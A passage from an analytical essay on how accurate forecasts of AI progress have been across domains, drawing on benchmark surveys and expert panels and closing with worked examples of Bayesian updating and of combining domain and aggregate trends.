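| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose less than a fifth as much as predicted. Measured by time horizon, progress in the same field was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on which version of the forecast is used. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), judged that the predictions for August had come true in September. The review included a computer-use score that exceeded the forecast. The overall figure of 65% also depends on the averaging method. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power.

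The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting studies, has a longer record but few results for separate domains. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts that 169 people made on 38 questions in 2022. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, did about as well as subject experts. Both groups were badly wrong on mathematics. The institute reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

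Most of the forecasts from the institute's newer panel are for later dates. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040. The panel also forecasts METR's time horizon in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Those forecasts will eventually test the panel's views on software, but comparing domains would require the same kind of question about bookkeeping or biology.

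### Whether errors differ by domain

The best comparison across domains comes from a survey in which 421 people forecast the top scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. The last column compares the actual gain with the expected one. For the four percentage scores, it uses log-odds, so that gains near the top of a test count properly:

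| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| RE-Bench (machine learning) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |

The errors differ across domains, but they don't follow the pattern that ease of verification would suggest. Software fell furthest short of its forecast, even though it has the most data and good automatic tests. That forecast may have been close to the highest achievable score, since all the models that Epoch AI had run had solved only 87% of the problems between them. Computer use did better than expected, which fits the domain-by-domain view if the cause was developers buying copied websites. Programs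 can check the results on all five benchmarks, so the survey provides no evidence about domains where checking is difficult.

Biology is a rough substitute. The same forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Epoch AI also mentions a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people in biology. Forecasters expected too little progress in biology, as they had in olympiad mathematics, even though laboratory work is expensive to verify. OpenAI's rating is weak evidence about the rate of progress, because it is a company's decision about risk and not a measurement of ability.

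Forecasts can be accurate even when progress is very uneven, as when someone correctly predicts fast progress in coding and slow progress in biology. The domain-by-domain view implies only that forecasts should fail where developers' purchases of data and training environments were larger or smaller than people expected. Testing this requires a record of those purchases.

Greenblatt's largest error does concern tasks that are easy to verify. By spring 2026, he thought models' time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas were about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He had expected them to be 4 times longer. At the pace of 2025, when time horizons doubled about every three and a half months, this fivefold error equals eight months of progress. He also thought time horizons on random tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than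 on METR's tasks, but that this gap wasn't growing quickly.

Supporters of the domain-by-domain view can cite the factor of 20, though Greenblatt attributes it only partly to training. Easy checking helps developers train the model, but it also helps the model while it works. An agent can write tests, try a change, see what fails and keep going until its mistakes are gone. Greenblatt distinguishes tasks the agent can check for itself from tasks only its trainers can check, and he thinks performance drops more between these two groups than between the second group and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If so, buying a better verifier for training would close only the smaller gap, unless the agent could also use the verifier while working.

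His own trials also suggest that making work easy to check isn't enough where progress depends on new ideas. Agents completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects. On an AI research problem that was equally easy to check, they achieved only a few days' to just over a week's worth, mostly because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them. These are one person's estimates from a handful of projects.

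Forecast errors also seem to vary more with time than with domain. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later during 2025, when benchmarks lagged behind its scenario. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecast for fully automated coding about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 for one author. Greenblatt and Cotra revised their views in the same direction in the same months. They were all watching the same few software results, so their agreement isn't independent evidence about AI in general.

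People who agree about benchmark scores can still disagree about what the scores mean, so accurate forecasts can't settle every part of the dispute. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to do every job better than humans by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil of Mechanize, who expects the most important changes to take decades because he doubts that benchmarks measure what matters.

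### Updating on one result

This example uses invented probabilities to show how much a single test should change a forecaster's mind. The forecaster starts out 40% confident that training transfers strongly and 60% confident that it transfers weakly. The steady-trend view isn't a third option, because it is compatible with both.

The organisers run the secret benchmark, and the new models score close to what their ECI predicts. The forecaster had thought this result 60% likely with strong transfer and 10% likely with weak transfer. By Bayes' rule:

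probability of strong transfer = (0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 80%

Now suppose there was a 30% chance that developers had secretly trained on similar tasks, and that such training makes a high score 60% likely even if transfer is weak. The chance of a high score with weak transfer becomes 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 25%. The update is then much smaller:

| Result | Chance with strong transfer | Chance with weak transfer | Belief in strong transfer afterwards |
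|---|---|---|---|
| High score, no secret training possible | 60% | 10% | 80% |
| High score, secret training possible | 60% | 25% | 62% |
| Low score, secret training possible | 40% | 75% | 26% |

Secrecy reduces the rise in the forecaster's belief from 40 percentage points to 22. A low score is still informative because secret training would have made it less likely. If the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely whether or not overall progress stays on trend, it shouldn't change their belief in the steady-trend view.

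Scores in 20 domains are not 20 independent pieces of evidence, because a developer that trained on a broad secret collection of tasks could have raised them all together.

### Combining an aggregate trend with domain estimates

Someone who needs a forecast for bookkeeping will usually have a long record of overall progress and only a few bookkeeping scores. A standard way to combine them is a weighted average:

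forecast rate = w × (rate measured in the domain) + (1 − w) × (overall rate)

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the rate measured in the domain, and τ is the standard deviation of true rates between domains. A short, noisy record makes σ large, which keeps the forecast near the overall trend. If domains advance at very different rates, τ is large and the forecast gives more weight to the domain's own record.

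The views about transfer matter here because they imply different values of τ. Suppose overall progress is 15 index points a year and the few available bookkeeping scores suggest 5, with a standard error of 5. Strong transfer might mean that true rates differ by only about 2 points, and weak transfer that they differ by 10. These values are also invented:

| Assumption | τ | Weight on the bookkeeping record | Forecast rate |
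|---|---|---|---|
| Strong transfer | 2 | 14% | 13.6 points a year |
| Weak transfer | 10 | 80% | 7.0 points a year |

A forecaster who gives strong transfer a probability of 62% should expect about 11 points a year. Slow past progress in bookkeeping is some evidence of weak transfer, so the best estimate is slightly lower. With more precise measurements, the forecast would depend less on which view the forecaster holds. If the standard error were 1, the two forecasts would be 7.0 and 5.1 points a year.

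An average forecast doesn't show possible jumps. If there is a 30% chance that a developer will buy bookkeeping environments that would add 15 points next year, the expected gain rises from 11 points to 15.5, but the actual gain is likely to be about 11 or about 26. A firm deciding whether to retrain its staff should plan for both possibilities.

Finally, the range should include errors that affect every domain. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A range based only on one expert's uncertainty should therefore be widened by a factor of about 1.4. Forecasts for separate domains should roughly average to the overall forecast. If the overall forecast proves 5 points a year too low, as many did in early 2026, most of the domain forecasts built on it will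 also be too low.
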